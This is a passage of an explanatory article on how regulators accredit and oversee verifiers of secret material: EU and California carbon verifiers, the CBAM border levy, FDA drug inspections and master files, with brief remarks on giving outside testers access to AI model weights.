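# How regulators accredit verifiers when the audited object is a trade secret

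## What accreditation is, and why a trade secret makes it harder

Accreditation is an authorised body's formal finding that a verifier is competent and impartial enough to do a defined kind of checking. A verifier may be an auditor, an inspector, a testing laboratory or anyone else who checks another party's claims or product. Regulators rely on accreditation when they want something checked but have neither the staff nor the specialist knowledge to do it themselves. According to *About Accreditation*, a short guide from Lithuania's accreditation body, LASA, the law requires accreditation for organisations that check certain regulated goods, including toys and lifts.

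A toy is easy to check because anyone who doubts the laboratory's result can buy the same toy and test it again. Other things are not on sale, and their owners may lawfully keep them secret. Governments have found ways to check four such things, using a different kind of verifier for each. Private firms verify the production data behind factories' carbon reports, and civil servants inspect drug factories, including their manufacturing processes. Laboratories test encryption products whose source code is secret, and auditors with security clearances examine contractors' work on classified defence programmes. Developers of the most capable AI models now face a similar demand to let outsiders examine systems whose inner workings are among the developers' most valuable secrets.

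### The chain of trust

The audited party is the company or agency whose claims or product need checking. The verifier checks them and issues a report or certificate. An accreditation body assesses the verifier and can grant, suspend or withdraw its accreditation. The regulator requires the check and accepts the results of accredited verifiers without repeating their work.

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008) sets out this arrangement. Each member state appoints a single national accreditation body, which acts with the state's authority and does not operate for profit. It may not do verifiers' work, advise them, own shares in them or compete with its counterparts abroad. The people who assess a verifier may not also decide whether to accredit it. A verifier must normally apply in its own country, which makes it hard to shop around for a lenient accreditation body. If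 a verifier loses its competence or commits a serious breach, the accreditation body must restrict, suspend or withdraw its certificate, and the verifier can appeal.

Member states may also choose not to use accreditation, but they must then give the European Commission documentary evidence that the organisations they have chosen are competent. Accreditation is thus the usual proof of competence in EU law, but not the only one. Government inspectors, for instance, commonly get their authority from statute and do not need a certificate from an accreditation body.

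Accreditation bodies check one another through peer evaluation. Under the European Union regulation, the outcome is public, and national authorities must accept the certificates of any body that has passed, as well as the findings of the verifiers it has accredited. Outside stakeholders may help supervise the system but may not take part in individual evaluations.

Worldwide, two associations used to run arrangements of this kind. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) covered testing, calibration and inspection, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) covered certification and the verification of claims. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) replaced both on 1 January 2026. According to its *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026), one recognition arrangement now covers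 what the older two did, regional groups still support the peer evaluations, and existing accreditations keep their recognition. ENAC, the Spanish accreditation body, reports that 156 accreditation bodies were among the members admitted in 2025, and Global ACI (2026) announced in September that Germany's had also joined. A regulator in one country can therefore rely on a laboratory in another that nobody from its own government has visited.

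### What the general standards require

Technical standards from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, underpin the laws. ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, defines accreditation as a third party's attestation that a verifier has formally demonstrated its competence for specific tasks (ISO, 2017). ISO reviewed the standard in 2023 and kept the text in force. Accreditation therefore always has a scope, so a laboratory's accreditation to test toys for lead does not cover inspecting lifts. Accreditation bodies must also stop verifiers from implying that accreditation amounts to approval of the product. Accreditation attests to the verifier's competence, and a competent verifier can still get a particular case wrong.

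Verifiers have standards of their own, according to the kind of work they do:

- ISO/IEC 17025 is for laboratories. They must use methods that suit the purpose, trace their measurements back to recognised references and know how uncertain their results are.
- ISO/IEC 17020 is for inspection bodies. ISO (2026) describes inspection as the examination of an item, which can be a product, an installation, a process or a service, to determine whether it meets requirements. The latest edition dates from March 2026. According to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, a notice from the United Kingdom's accreditation body, it has stronger requirements on impartiality and independence, and inspection bodies have three years to move to it.
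- ISO/IEC 17029 is for bodies that check claims. They verify claims about what has already happened, such as last year's emissions, and validate claims about the future, such as the savings a planned project will bring. ISO 14065 adapts it to environmental information.

The standards in this family share much of their wording. ISO's committee on conformity assessment sets mandatory elements on impartiality, confidentiality, complaints and management systems, according to *Specific Accreditation Guidance ISO IEC 17020 2026 Gap Analysis* (2026) from NATA, an Australian accreditation body. *Revision of the common elements in CASCO standards*, a notice from the German standards institute DIN, says that the procedure defining this shared text replaced a set of separate documents in 2014 and that a working group is responsible for revising it.

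To protect impartiality, ISO/IEC 17011 requires an accreditation body to search continually for conflicts of interest, meaning ties that give someone a reason to favour one result, in its ownership, finances, contracts and staff. The body must record what it does about each one, and its top management must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the body must refuse to accredit. It must also publish its impartiality policy and give interested parties a voice without letting any of them predominate. The verifier still pays the accreditation body's fees, much as an audited party often pays its verifier, so the rules manage the resulting pressure without removing it. The standard lists those fees among the verifier's ordinary obligations.

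ISO requires accreditation bodies to treat everything they learn in their work as proprietary, unless the verifier has published it or agreed to its release. The same duty applies to committee members and contractors. If the law compels a disclosure, the accreditation body must tell the verifier, unless the law forbids it. A few facts must be public, mainly which verifiers hold accreditation, for what work, and which have lost it, though the standard allows exceptions, for example for security reasons.

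The access clauses are more awkward for the owner of a trade secret. An accreditation body must normally visit each verifier at least every two years, and the verifier must give assessors access to its premises, staff and records and let them watch it work. If that work takes place on a client's site, the verifier must have a contract that requires the client to admit the assessors. To check whether a verifier can interpret a chemical plant's production logs, an assessor may therefore have to be in the plant while the verifier reads them.

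### Accreditation, certification, licensing and registration

Certification is a formal judgement on a product, process, management system or person, and accreditation is a formal judgement on the organisation that does the certifying. For example, a company can get a certificate that it manages its AI systems in line with the standard ISO/IEC 42001, and UKAS has been developing accreditation for the bodies that issue those certificates.

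A licence is permission from the state to do something otherwise unlawful. Even a skilled doctor needs one to practise medicine in an American state. Registration puts a person's name on an official list, sometimes as a formality and sometimes only after proof of skill. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a policy paper from a previous British government, describes the more demanding kind, in which an authority assesses a person's existing skills against professional standards. Dentistry is one of its examples.

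Official documents do not always keep to these meanings. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, published a consultancy's study on "technology accreditation" that uses the word to mean the approval of a technology, product or service, which most of the field would call certification.

In the British roadmap, the department counted more than 524 companies in the country's market for AI assurance, the business of checking whether AI systems are trustworthy. It judged the market too immature for accreditation because the services differed too much for general requirements to fit them, and there were few standards against which anyone could assess the firms. The department preferred to start with the skills of individuals. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, nevertheless calls for explicit consideration of AI when the Commission revises the 2008 regulation,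 in its *EA position on the revision of Regulation 765* (2025).

### What a trade secret is, and how it ends

Article 39 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, requires members to protect undisclosed information that meets three conditions. The information must be secret, meaning that people who normally deal with such information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it. It must have commercial value because it is secret, and the person lawfully in control of it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. United States federal law similarly requires that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret and that it derives economic value from others not knowing it. The federal definition, which Congress last amended in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, includes formulas, processes, programs and codes among its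 examples.

IPPT's *Trade Secrets*, a textbook chapter on intellectual property, notes that the inventor of a manufacturing method can often choose between a patent and a trade secret. To get a patent, she must describe the method clearly enough for a skilled person to carry it out, and in return she gets exclusive rights for at least twenty years from filing. A trade secret has no fixed term. Its protection ends once the industry knows the information, whoever was at fault, and a court cannot make the information secret again. Under Article 39, the holder can act against a person who broke a confidence, and against anyone who acquired the information knowing of the breach or grossly negligent in not knowing. It is harder to act against a competitor who learned it innocently.

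A trade secret remains protected when its holder shows it to one verifier under a duty of confidence, because the trade at large still does not know it. Showing it to a verifier who owes no such duty is riskier, since the holder may struggle to prove that it took reasonable steps to keep the information secret. Article 39 of the TRIPS Agreement also binds regulators. A government that requires undisclosed test data before it approves a new drug or farm chemical must protect the data against unfair commercial use. It must also protect them against disclosure, unless disclosure is necessary to protect the public or safeguards against unfair use are in place. Classified defence information is protected on separate national security grounds, but the practical difficulty of giving a verifier access is much the same.

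Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Many developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, keep the weights secret. Weights differ from factory records partly because anyone who copies them can run the model. A tester with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. A tester with white-box access can examine the weights and the model's internal states, but may or may not be able to copy them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported that assurance providers often struggle to get the information they need about AI systems, partly because the firms they audit worry about commercial confidentiality.

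### Access, independence and confidentiality

Outsiders cannot repeat the check on a trade secret because they see only the verdict and perhaps a summary, not the evidence. If a verifier is careless or eager to please its client, a rival laboratory or a customer is unlikely to catch the mistake. The public therefore has to trust both the verifier and the body that accredited it.

A regulator can check a verifier's work by sending an assessor to watch or by ordering a back-check, an independent repeat of a sample of the work. Both expose the secret to more people. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the secret in a given year, independently of the others. With ten people, the chance of at least one leak is about 1% a year. With a hundred, it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Real risks are neither equal nor independent, and how people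 get access matters as well as how many have it. An auditor who reads records on the owner's premises and leaves with a page of notes exposes far less than one who takes copies home.

Any regime for checking secrets therefore has to settle three questions. The first is access, meaning what the verifier may see, where, and whether it may take anything away. The second is independence, including who chooses and pays the verifier and whether there is rotation, a rule that a verifier must stop checking the same party after a set number of years. The third is confidentiality, meaning how the secret is protected, from contracts and criminal penalties to locked rooms and special hardware. These aims can conflict. Rotation may protect independence, but every change of verifier exposes the secret to new people. A strict duty of silence protects the secret, but the check is pointless if that duty stops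 the verifier from reporting a fault.

### Kinds of evidence

Written rules are the easiest evidence to find, but they show what verifiers must do and don't show whether verifiers follow them. Economic theory predicts how auditors would behave if they responded to incentives in some assumed way. It can help explain why a rule might fail, but it cannot establish that the rule does fail. Experiments in which researchers change one thing, such as who pays the auditor, and compare the results can establish cause, at least in the country and trade where they were run. Statistical studies cover far more of the ordinary work of auditors and inspectors, but their findings are harder to interpret. For example, if auditors who stay long with a client write milder reports, they may have grown friendly with the client, or the client may have improved.

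Documented failures show how a regime can fail, but they are a poor guide to how often it fails, because a fault that every verifier missed or a leak that nobody traced leaves no case to study. Confidentiality makes this worse, since the regimes that keep the most secret also publish the least about their own mistakes. The record for testers of frontier models is short, consisting of recent laws, accounts of the access developers have given so far, and technical trials. These trials can show that a method works on a particular model, but not that a developer would agree to it.

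## Written rules: carbon emission verifiers

In the European Union's Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), a factory or power station must surrender one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. Allowances cost money, so the company that runs the plant, known in EU law as the operator, gains by under-reporting emissions. A private firm must verify each plant's annual emissions report before it goes to the regulator. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067*, amended three times since, governs both the verification and the accreditation of the firms that do it.

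### One annual verification, step by step

The operator hires the verifier. Before signing the contract, the verifier must decide whether it can do the job by weighing the risks, checking that its accreditation covers the industry and estimating the time it will need. The contract must let it charge for more time if the plant proves more complicated than expected or the data contain errors, whereas under a strictly fixed fee it would lose money by doing extra checks.

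The operator then gives the verifier its emissions permit, risk assessment, written procedures and monitoring plan, the regulator-approved description of how the plant measures its emissions. If a different firm did last year's verification, the verifier also gets that firm's report. The verifier uses these papers first for a strategic analysis, an initial look at the size and complexity of the task, and then for a risk analysis. The European Commission distinguishes inherent risk, the chance that a figure is wrong, from control risk, the chance that the operator's own checks will miss the mistake. Detection risk is the chance that the verifier misses it too. The higher the inherent and control risks, the more data the verifier has to test.

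The verifier then visits the site, where the operator must let it examine the measuring devices, interview staff and check that the monitoring plan includes every source of emissions. The verifier may skip the visit in a few cases, such as for some plants that burn only natural gas and some offshore platforms, normally with the regulator's agreement. It must visit when it verifies a plant for the first time, when the monitoring plan has changed significantly, or when it has not visited in the previous two reporting periods.

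The verifier also traces figures from their original source, such as a meter reading or a fuel invoice, to the final report. It recalculates totals, looks for odd jumps and compares the data with outside sources. It may check only a sample if the risk analysis justifies it. When it finds an error in the sample, it must ask the operator for the cause and decide whether to test more. A mistyped invoice may need only a correction, but a faulty meter affects every reading after the fault began.

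### When an error is material

The verifier must tell the operator about every error it finds, even small ones, and the operator must correct them. The materiality threshold applies to errors that the operator leaves uncorrected. The European Commission sets it at 2% of total reported emissions for the largest category of plants and 5% for the rest. The 2% threshold also applies to airlines that emit more than 500,000 tonnes of fossil carbon dioxide a year.

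For a steelworks in the largest category that reports 1,000,000 tonnes, the threshold is 20,000 tonnes, or 2%. If a faulty gas meter leaves 19,000 tonnes out of the report and the operator will not correct it, the verifier may still find the report satisfactory, but must describe the error in its own verification report, which goes to the regulator. If the meter missed 21,000 tonnes, the verifier could not approve the report. Errors are added together, so a second omission of 2,000 tonnes in the first case would bring the total to 21,000 tonnes, above the threshold.

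At an assumed price of €70 per allowance, the 19,000 missing tonnes are worth €1.33 million, so a purely numerical test would let operators profit from understating their emissions. To address this, the regulation lets the verifier treat a smaller error as material because of its size, nature and circumstances. This would presumably catch an operator that deliberately kept its errors just under 2%, if the verifier were willing to call them material.

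Before the verifier issues its report, an independent reviewer checks the whole file. The reviewer must be as qualified as the lead auditor, who heads the verification team, and must have had no part in the work under review. But the verifier appoints the reviewer and may not outsource the review. The review therefore protects better against carelessness than against commercial pressure, because the reviewer and the lead auditor belong to the same firm, which suffers if it loses the client.

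The verifier then gives one of four opinions: the operator's report is satisfactory, it contains uncorrected material misstatements, breaches of the permit or monitoring plan leave too much unclear, or the scope of the verification was too limited. The last matters most for trade secrets, because the verifier can use it when the operator has not made enough information available. An operator can withhold a record, but it will not get a satisfactory opinion if the verifier needed that record. A satisfactory opinion provides only "reasonable assurance", which the regulation defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance.

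The Commission has begun to replace the verifier with software for airlines' reports on their climate effects other than those from carbon dioxide. Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2025/1192* (2025), a Norwegian page on the latest amendment, reproduces its recitals, some of which cover these reports. If the Commission's tracking system, or an outside tool it has approved, fills in an airline's report and the airline changes none of the input, the report counts as verified. An airline that uses its own data or calculation methods still needs a verifier.

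### How verifiers get and lose accreditation

A verifier applies to a national accreditation body, which assesses it against the regulation and ISO 14065, the standard for bodies that check environmental information. Each scope of accreditation covers a group of activities, so a firm accredited for oil refining cannot verify a cement works without an extension. It also needs a separate scope to verify the production data that determine how many free allowances a plant receives. A country may also let a different authority certify individuals as verifiers.

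The assessors read the applicant's procedures, visit its offices to examine a sample of its past files, and watch its staff carry out a verification, which is called a witnessed audit. The European Commission requires office visits and witnessing every year after that. A certificate lasts at most five years, and the accreditation body can order an extraordinary assessment at any time.

The accreditation body must suspend a verifier's accreditation or narrow its scope if the verifier commits a serious breach, fails repeatedly or breaks the body's own conditions. It must withdraw accreditation if the verifier does not fix the cause of a suspension, if a court finds a senior manager or a member of the verification staff guilty of fraud, or if the verifier has knowingly given false information or concealed information. These decisions take effect as soon as the verifier is notified.

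The accreditation body sees how a verifier works, while the regulator sees the reports that come out, so neither can judge the verifier well alone. The regulation therefore makes them exchange information on a fixed calendar:

- By 15 November, each verifier tells its accreditation body where and when it plans to work and who will be on each team.
- By 31 December, the accreditation body sends regulators its programme for the coming season, including the audits it intends to witness.
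- By 1 June, it reports to them on the results of its surveillance, on complaints and on what it did about them.
- Once a year, regulators send the accreditation body what they learned from checking reports, inspecting plants and reading verifiers' files.

If a regulator finds that a verifier has broken the rules, the accreditation body must treat the finding as a formal complaint and reply within three months. It must also warn the authorities in every member state where a suspended verifier works. Anyone can look up a verifier's scope and any sanctions in a public database.

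### California: the regulator as accreditation body

California runs its own carbon market, now called Cap-and-Invest. The California Air Resources Board's *Regulation for the Mandatory Reporting of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* requires refineries, cement works and a few other kinds of plant, whatever their size, to report their emissions. Many others must report if they emit at least 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. Independent verification is generally compulsory above 25,000 tonnes. It is due by 10 August each year, according to the Board's *Mandatory GHG Reporting*.

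The Board accredits verifiers itself, whereas the EU regulation requires a clear separation between the accreditation body and the regulator. According to Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, the Board accredits individual lead verifiers and verifiers, who must reapply every three years, as well as their firms. It can therefore act against a person who keeps doing bad work, without having to persuade another agency. The drawback is that the same agency writes the rules, uses the data and judges the verifiers who check that data. An earlier voluntary programme, the California Registry, worked more like the European system. It accepted firms that ANSI, an American standards organisation, had accredited under ISO 14065 after observing them at their offices and during a verification.

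The EU regulation bans some conflicts of interest outright. A verifier may not own the operator or belong to it, help write its monitoring plan or emissions report, or maintain its reporting system. It must also be independent of anyone who trades allowances. For less obvious ties, the verifier judges the risk itself and keeps records for the accreditation body to inspect.

In California, the verifier files a conflict-of-interest assessment with the Board for each client, and section 95133 of the code defines three levels of risk. The risk is high, and the verifier is ruled out, if the two companies share managers or the verifier recently helped with the client's emissions reporting. The risk is low if no such tie exists and the verifier's other recent work for the client was worth less than 20% of the proposed verification fee. Otherwise the risk is medium, and the verifier must give the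 Board a satisfactory plan for reducing it. The Board therefore sees the difficult cases before the work begins, while in Europe an accreditation body may find them only afterwards, when it checks a sample of files.

Both systems require rotation, but the EU requires it only of the lead auditor, so the firm can keep the client indefinitely. California's limit applies to both the firm and its verifiers, and comparable audits under voluntary programmes count towards it, according to Justia's *California Code of Regulations*. The table gives the California periods as they stood before the California Air Resources Board opened the code's verification sections to amendment in 2026.

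| | Who must stop | After how long | Length of break |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, factories and power stations | Lead auditor | Five consecutive years | Three years |
| EU, airlines | Lead auditor | Six annual verifications | Three years |
| California | Verification firm and its verifiers | Six consecutive years | At least three years |

The five-year count for European plants covers only verifications after 1 January 2021, so the first lead auditors to reach the limit had to stand down in 2026. Neither rule guarantees that new people will keep checking a plant, because two lead auditors at one European firm can alternate at the same plant for decades, and so can two Californian firms. The European rule exposes a plant's secrets to fewer new people, since the replacement often comes from a firm that already holds the files.

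### Who pays the verifier

In both systems, the audited party chooses and pays the verifier. The EU regulation's articles don't justify this, but two of them suggest part of the reasoning. Article 6 describes verification partly as a service that gives the operator information it can use to improve its monitoring. Article 67 applies the EU's mutual recognition of accreditation to carbon verifiers, which creates a European market where operators can choose verifiers by price and expertise. In practical terms, this arrangement also keeps the cost off public budgets and lets a company with secrets pick a firm it trusts to keep them.

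None of this removes the verifier's reason to please its client. Under the regulation, a verifier that returns to the same client is to consider the risk to its impartiality each year and take measures to reduce it, but the regulation doesn't specify which measures. Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a more drastic remedy, in which the audited plants no longer chose or paid their auditors.

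### Public emissions, private production data

Emissions are the part of the report that the public can see. Article 15a of the EU ETS directive requires authorities to disclose reports on emissions but protects information covered by professional secrecy. California similarly treats emissions data as public and lets companies claim confidentiality for other information. The state publishes summaries of reported emissions every year, according to *MRR Validation & Verification*, a page by SCS Global Services, one of the accredited firms.

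Companies usually want to protect their production volumes, fuel contracts and process details, but a verifier cannot avoid seeing them. It needs fuel records to check emissions and output figures to check a plant's claim to free allowances, because the number of allowances depends partly on how much the plant makes. The verified output figures go to the regulator in a separate report.

The verifier must also keep a file with enough evidence to support its opinion, so some of the plant's secrets leave the site. The independent reviewer and the accreditation body's assessors may read that file, and the regulator can demand it. The European Commission requires adequate confidentiality arrangements and refers to ISO 14065 for the details. It does not require locked reading rooms or special computers, so protection depends mainly on contracts, professional duty and the threat of losing accreditation.

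Publishing a plant's emissions can itself reveal how much it produces. If a rival knows that a steelmaking process emits about two tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, and a plant using it reports 1,000,000 tonnes of emissions, the rival can estimate that the plant made about 500,000 tonnes of steel. Regulators accept this because the market cannot work unless outsiders can see who emitted what.

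### The border levy: keeping data from the customer

Since 1 January 2026 the EU has fully applied its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), a carbon levy on imported iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. The importer owes the levy, but the foreign producer holds the emissions data. Importers can declare either EU default values or the producer's actual emissions, which an accredited verifier must check (Pollution Online, *TÜV SÜD Receives CBAM Accreditation*, 2026). The deadline for verifying 2026 data is September 2027.

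A foreign producer, unlike a European one, can refuse to admit a verifier and leave its customer to use the default value, which may be higher than its real emissions. To get credit for cleaner production, it has to show someone its records, and it has reason not to show them to the customer. A buyer who knows how much fuel a steelworks burns per tonne can estimate its costs and use the estimate to bargain over price.

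The European Commission's *CBAM Registry* serves both importers and the operators of foreign plants. Under Regulation (EU) 2023/956, which created the levy, a producer can register its plant there, have its emissions verified and decide which importers may use the result. The importer needs the verified emissions of the goods it bought for its declaration, but the fuel and process records behind that figure can stay with the producer, its verifier and the authorities. The importer still learns the emissions per tonne, which may be enough to tell an efficient plant from a wasteful one. Verifiers have been able to get access to the registry since 1 September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU prepares for stricter carbon checks on imports with new guidance* (2026).

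The verification resembles the European kind. It must give reasonable assurance, and the National Law Review reports that verifiers must visit the site at least once every two years. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2551* (2025) sets the conditions for accreditation, and firms that already verify for the EU ETS can apply to extend the scope of their accreditation.

A verification firm based outside the EU must get its accreditation from an EU body. It can apply to any that offers the service, according to European Accreditation's *National accreditation bodies that intend to offer accreditation of verifiers*. CARES, a British certifier of reinforcing steel, got its accreditation from the Dutch body, as Haas (2026) reported in November in *CARES secures accreditation for EU CBAM verification*. Ukrainian firms can apply to the Swedish body, SWEDAC. According to Semenova, in *The technical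 details of SWEDAC’s accreditation of CBAM verifiers have been announced*, Ukraine's own accreditation agency is in effect a subcontractor for SWEDAC and has no influence on whom SWEDAC accredits.

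## Written rules: drug factory inspectors

If a drug factory turns away an inspector from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) without good reason, its drugs can no longer lawfully be sold in the United States. A steelworks outside the EU has much more choice, because it can turn away a carbon verifier and leave its customer to pay a levy calculated from a default emissions value.

FDA inspectors, whom the agency calls investigators, are civil servants. The factory does not choose them, and no accreditation body assesses them individually. The closest equivalent to accreditation is an assessment of the whole inspectorate, the government agency that employs them, by assessors from other countries' inspectorates. The FDA has let private verifiers into medical device plants but not drug plants.

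### The right of entry

Section 704 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (Title 21 of the U.S. Code) lets FDA employees enter any factory that makes drugs for interstate commerce. They must show their credentials and a written notice, come at a reasonable time and inspect in a reasonable manner. They do not need to suspect a violation.

In a plant that makes human medicines, inspectors may examine everything that bears on whether the drugs comply with the law, including "records, files, papers, processes, controls, and facilities". They may not inspect financial data, prices, sales figures other than shipments, most personnel files or some research data. Trade secrets are not exempt, so a manufacturer may not withhold, for example, the temperature at which it dries a powder.

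Since 2012 the FDA has also been able to request records before an inspection or instead of one. It must describe what it wants and explain why, and the company must send the records at its own expense. The FDA made little use of this power until the COVID-19 pandemic stopped most travel, according to *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In fiscal year 2024 these requests led to more than 60% of the quality-related additions to the FDA's import alerts, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. An import alert lets officials detain a company's shipments at the border without examining them first.

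### One inspection, step by step

The FDA has three main reasons to inspect a drug plant. Before it approves a new drug, it may check that the plant's records match the application and that the plant can make the drug as described. It makes surveillance visits to plants whose drugs are already on sale, using a risk model to decide which to visit first. It also investigates specific problems, such as a series of complaints. GAO counted 1,065 drug inspections in fiscal year 2023 and 4,743 plants subject to inspection in January 2024. Even if every inspection was at a different plant, the FDA inspected fewer than a quarter of the plants that year.

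On site, the investigator watches production, reads batch records and interviews staff. She may copy records and take photographs. She may also collect samples, but must leave a receipt for them. Before she leaves, section 704 requires her to give the plant a written report of any conditions that, in her judgement, suggest contaminated products or insanitary production. In practice this report is Form FDA 483, which also lists other departures from good manufacturing practice, the rules on how to make drugs consistently. The company can reply before the agency decides what to do.

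The FDA then reviews the findings and classifies the inspection as no action indicated, voluntary action indicated (the plant should correct the faults itself) or official action indicated (the faults are serious enough for regulatory action). In fiscal year 2019, 13% of inspections fell into the last class.

Drug companies help fund the FDA through fees, but they pay these fees regardless of what an inspection finds, so an investigator does not lose a client by writing a severe report. Federal law also bars officials from working on matters in which they have a financial interest. Section 704 does not require the FDA to rotate investigators, although researchers have studied what happens when the same investigator returns to a plant.

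### Obstruction makes the drug illegal

The law normally treats a drug as adulterated if it is contaminated or comes from a plant with poor controls. In 2012 Congress added section 501(j), which also treats a drug as adulterated if the factory's owner, operator or agent delays, denies or limits an inspection or refuses entry. The FDA does not have to show that anything is wrong with the drug. Congress extended the rule to medical devices in 2017.

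The FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device* (2024) gives examples of what may count as obstruction. A plant might send its staff home and tell the investigator that it is not producing anything, leave her in a conference room without the documents she needs, stop a production line so that she cannot watch it, or delete columns from a spreadsheet before handing it over.

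The FDA accepts reasonable explanations for delaying or limiting an inspection. A plant may keep an investigator out of a sterile area until she has put on the right gown, or take longer to produce a very large set of records. The plant may black out information that section 704 excludes from inspection, such as prices, but generally not information that the FDA is entitled to inspect. The guidance gives two acceptable reasons for refusing photographs, and both concern harm to the product, not secrecy.

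A drug maker that withholds a batch record risks losing the American market. This is a far stronger threat than under the carbon rules, where an operator that withholds a fuel record risks an unfavourable opinion from a firm it hired. The threat matters most abroad, where the FDA cannot force a plant to admit its inspectors but can stop the plant's products at the border. Even so, RAPS's *FDA warns Chinese API manufacturers for refusing records requests, quality oversight* describes warning letters to two Chinese makers of active ingredients that would not send the records the FDA requested.

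### What officials may not reveal

A plant cannot refuse to show its secrets, so the law makes the people who see them responsible for much of their protection. Section 301(j) of the same Act makes it a crime for anyone to reveal a trade-secret method or process learned through an inspection, or to use it for personal advantage. Officials may share it within the FDA's parent department, with a court hearing a case under the Act and with Congress. A first offence can bring up to a year in prison.

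The Trade Secrets Act, set out in the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, applies to federal officers and employees in every department. Besides manufacturing methods, it covers information about a company's operations, style of work, profits and losses, as listed in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. An official who discloses such information without legal authority faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must lose the job.

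Convicting someone may be harder than the wording suggests. According to the Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived page from its manual for prosecutors, the government must prove that the official knew that law, regulation or agency policy forbade the disclosure, so an honest mistake about what was confidential would not be enough. The threat of prison also doesn't help a company once a competitor has learned its process, and drug regulators have had leaks.

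The public can request inspection reports under the Freedom of Information Act, and the FDA publishes some itself. Before releasing a report, the agency blacks out trade secrets and confidential commercial information. For this purpose, it defines a trade secret more narrowly than the federal statute on trade secret theft does, as a plan, formula, process or device directly linked to production. A customer list does not qualify, but the FDA can still withhold it as confidential commercial information. A reader may therefore learn that workers failed to clean a tank, but not which drug they made in it. This protects the company but gives little help to a hospital pharmacist who wants to avoid the drug.

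### A file that the customer cannot read

Many drug companies buy their active ingredient, the substance that gives a medicine its effect, from another manufacturer. The regulator needs to know how the supplier makes it, since a different solvent or temperature can leave different impurities. But the supplier has good reason to hide the process from its customer, which could copy it or take it to a cheaper manufacturer.

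In the United States, the supplier can send the details straight to the FDA in a drug master file. The arrangement works as follows:

1. The supplier files a description of its materials, reaction steps, controls, impurities and test results. The FDA neither approves nor rejects the file at this stage.
2. The supplier writes a letter authorising the FDA to consult the file when it reviews a particular customer's drug. The customer puts a copy of the letter in its application in place of the missing details.
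3. FDA reviewers read the file alongside the application. If they find a fault in the file, they send the details to the supplier and tell the customer only that the file has deficiencies.
4. If the supplier later changes the process, it must update the file and notify every company it has authorised to rely on it.

The customer has no right to see any of the American file, although it can negotiate for some of it when it buys the ingredient. The European version, the active substance master file, formally separates an "applicant's part", which both the customer and the regulator get, from a "restricted part", which only the regulator gets. The applicant's part outlines the process and gives the ingredient's specification, likely impurities and stability. The restricted part describes the process in detail and includes the checks the supplier makes during production and the evidence that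 the process works reliably.

Suppose a supplier purifies an ingredient by dissolving it in toluene and cooling the solution slowly. Traces of toluene may remain, so the customer has to know about the solvent to test for it. The customer does not need the exact cooling rate, which can stay in the restricted part. EU law makes roughly this distinction. The supplier must give the customer all the data it needs to take responsibility for the medicine, and must promise in writing not to change the process without telling the customer.

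The registry for the EU's carbon border levy similarly lets a foreign producer's records bypass the importer. Master files go further, because the regulator reads the secret and can send inspectors to the supplier's plant to check whether workers follow the process on file. But only the regulator sees everything, so if its reviewers overlook a step that could create a dangerous impurity, the customer may not know to test for it.

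### How inspectorates assess one another

More than half of the plants that make drugs for the American market are abroad, and many also supply Europe, Japan or Canada. If regulators didn't trust each other's inspections, each country's inspectors would have to visit the same plants and learn the same trade secrets.

The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S) is a group of drug inspectorates that follow common standards. An agency that wants to join submits its laws, procedures, training records and rules on conflicts of interest. Assessors from member inspectorates review these documents, visit the agency and accompany its inspectors into factories. The members then decide whether to admit the agency, and they continue to reassess one another after admission. Joining can take years, even for a large agency. The FDA applied in 2005 and joined in 2011.

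Members of the scheme do not have to accept each other's findings. GAO reports that the scheme includes 43 regulators that have some other agreement with the FDA and 13 that have none. The FDA can consider their inspection reports along with other information, but it does not substitute them for its own inspections.

The FDA needs a mutual recognition agreement to use a foreign regulator's inspection in place of its own. Congress authorised such agreements in 2012 for foreign regulators capable of meeting American requirements. The agreement with the EU took effect for drug inspections in 2017. The FDA assessed each member state's inspectorate separately and finished recognising them for human medicines in 2019. It can now use a German report on a German plant instead of sending its own investigator. In March 2020 it began to recognise inspections that European regulators carry out outside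 the EU, such as those in India and China. A similar agreement with Switzerland followed in 2023.

Recognising another regulator's inspections is of limited use if the most important passages in its reports are redacted. The FDA therefore signs confidentiality commitments with foreign regulators, which allow it to share certain non-public information whether or not it recognises their inspections. In 2017 it made a new commitment that lets it send EU regulators full inspection reports, including trade secrets. American law allows this only if the foreign agency has the authority and proven ability to keep trade secrets confidential. In return, the company gets fewer inspections, but more officials can read about its processes, including some who answer to foreign courts.

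Regulators cooperate less consistently than one would expect from their agreements. According to RAPS's *EMA reports on international API inspection sharing effort*, the European Medicines Agency found that regulators readily share their plans for inspecting ingredient makers but have made only moderate progress on sharing reports. Joint inspections had halved since the previous reporting period.

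### Private inspectors for device plants

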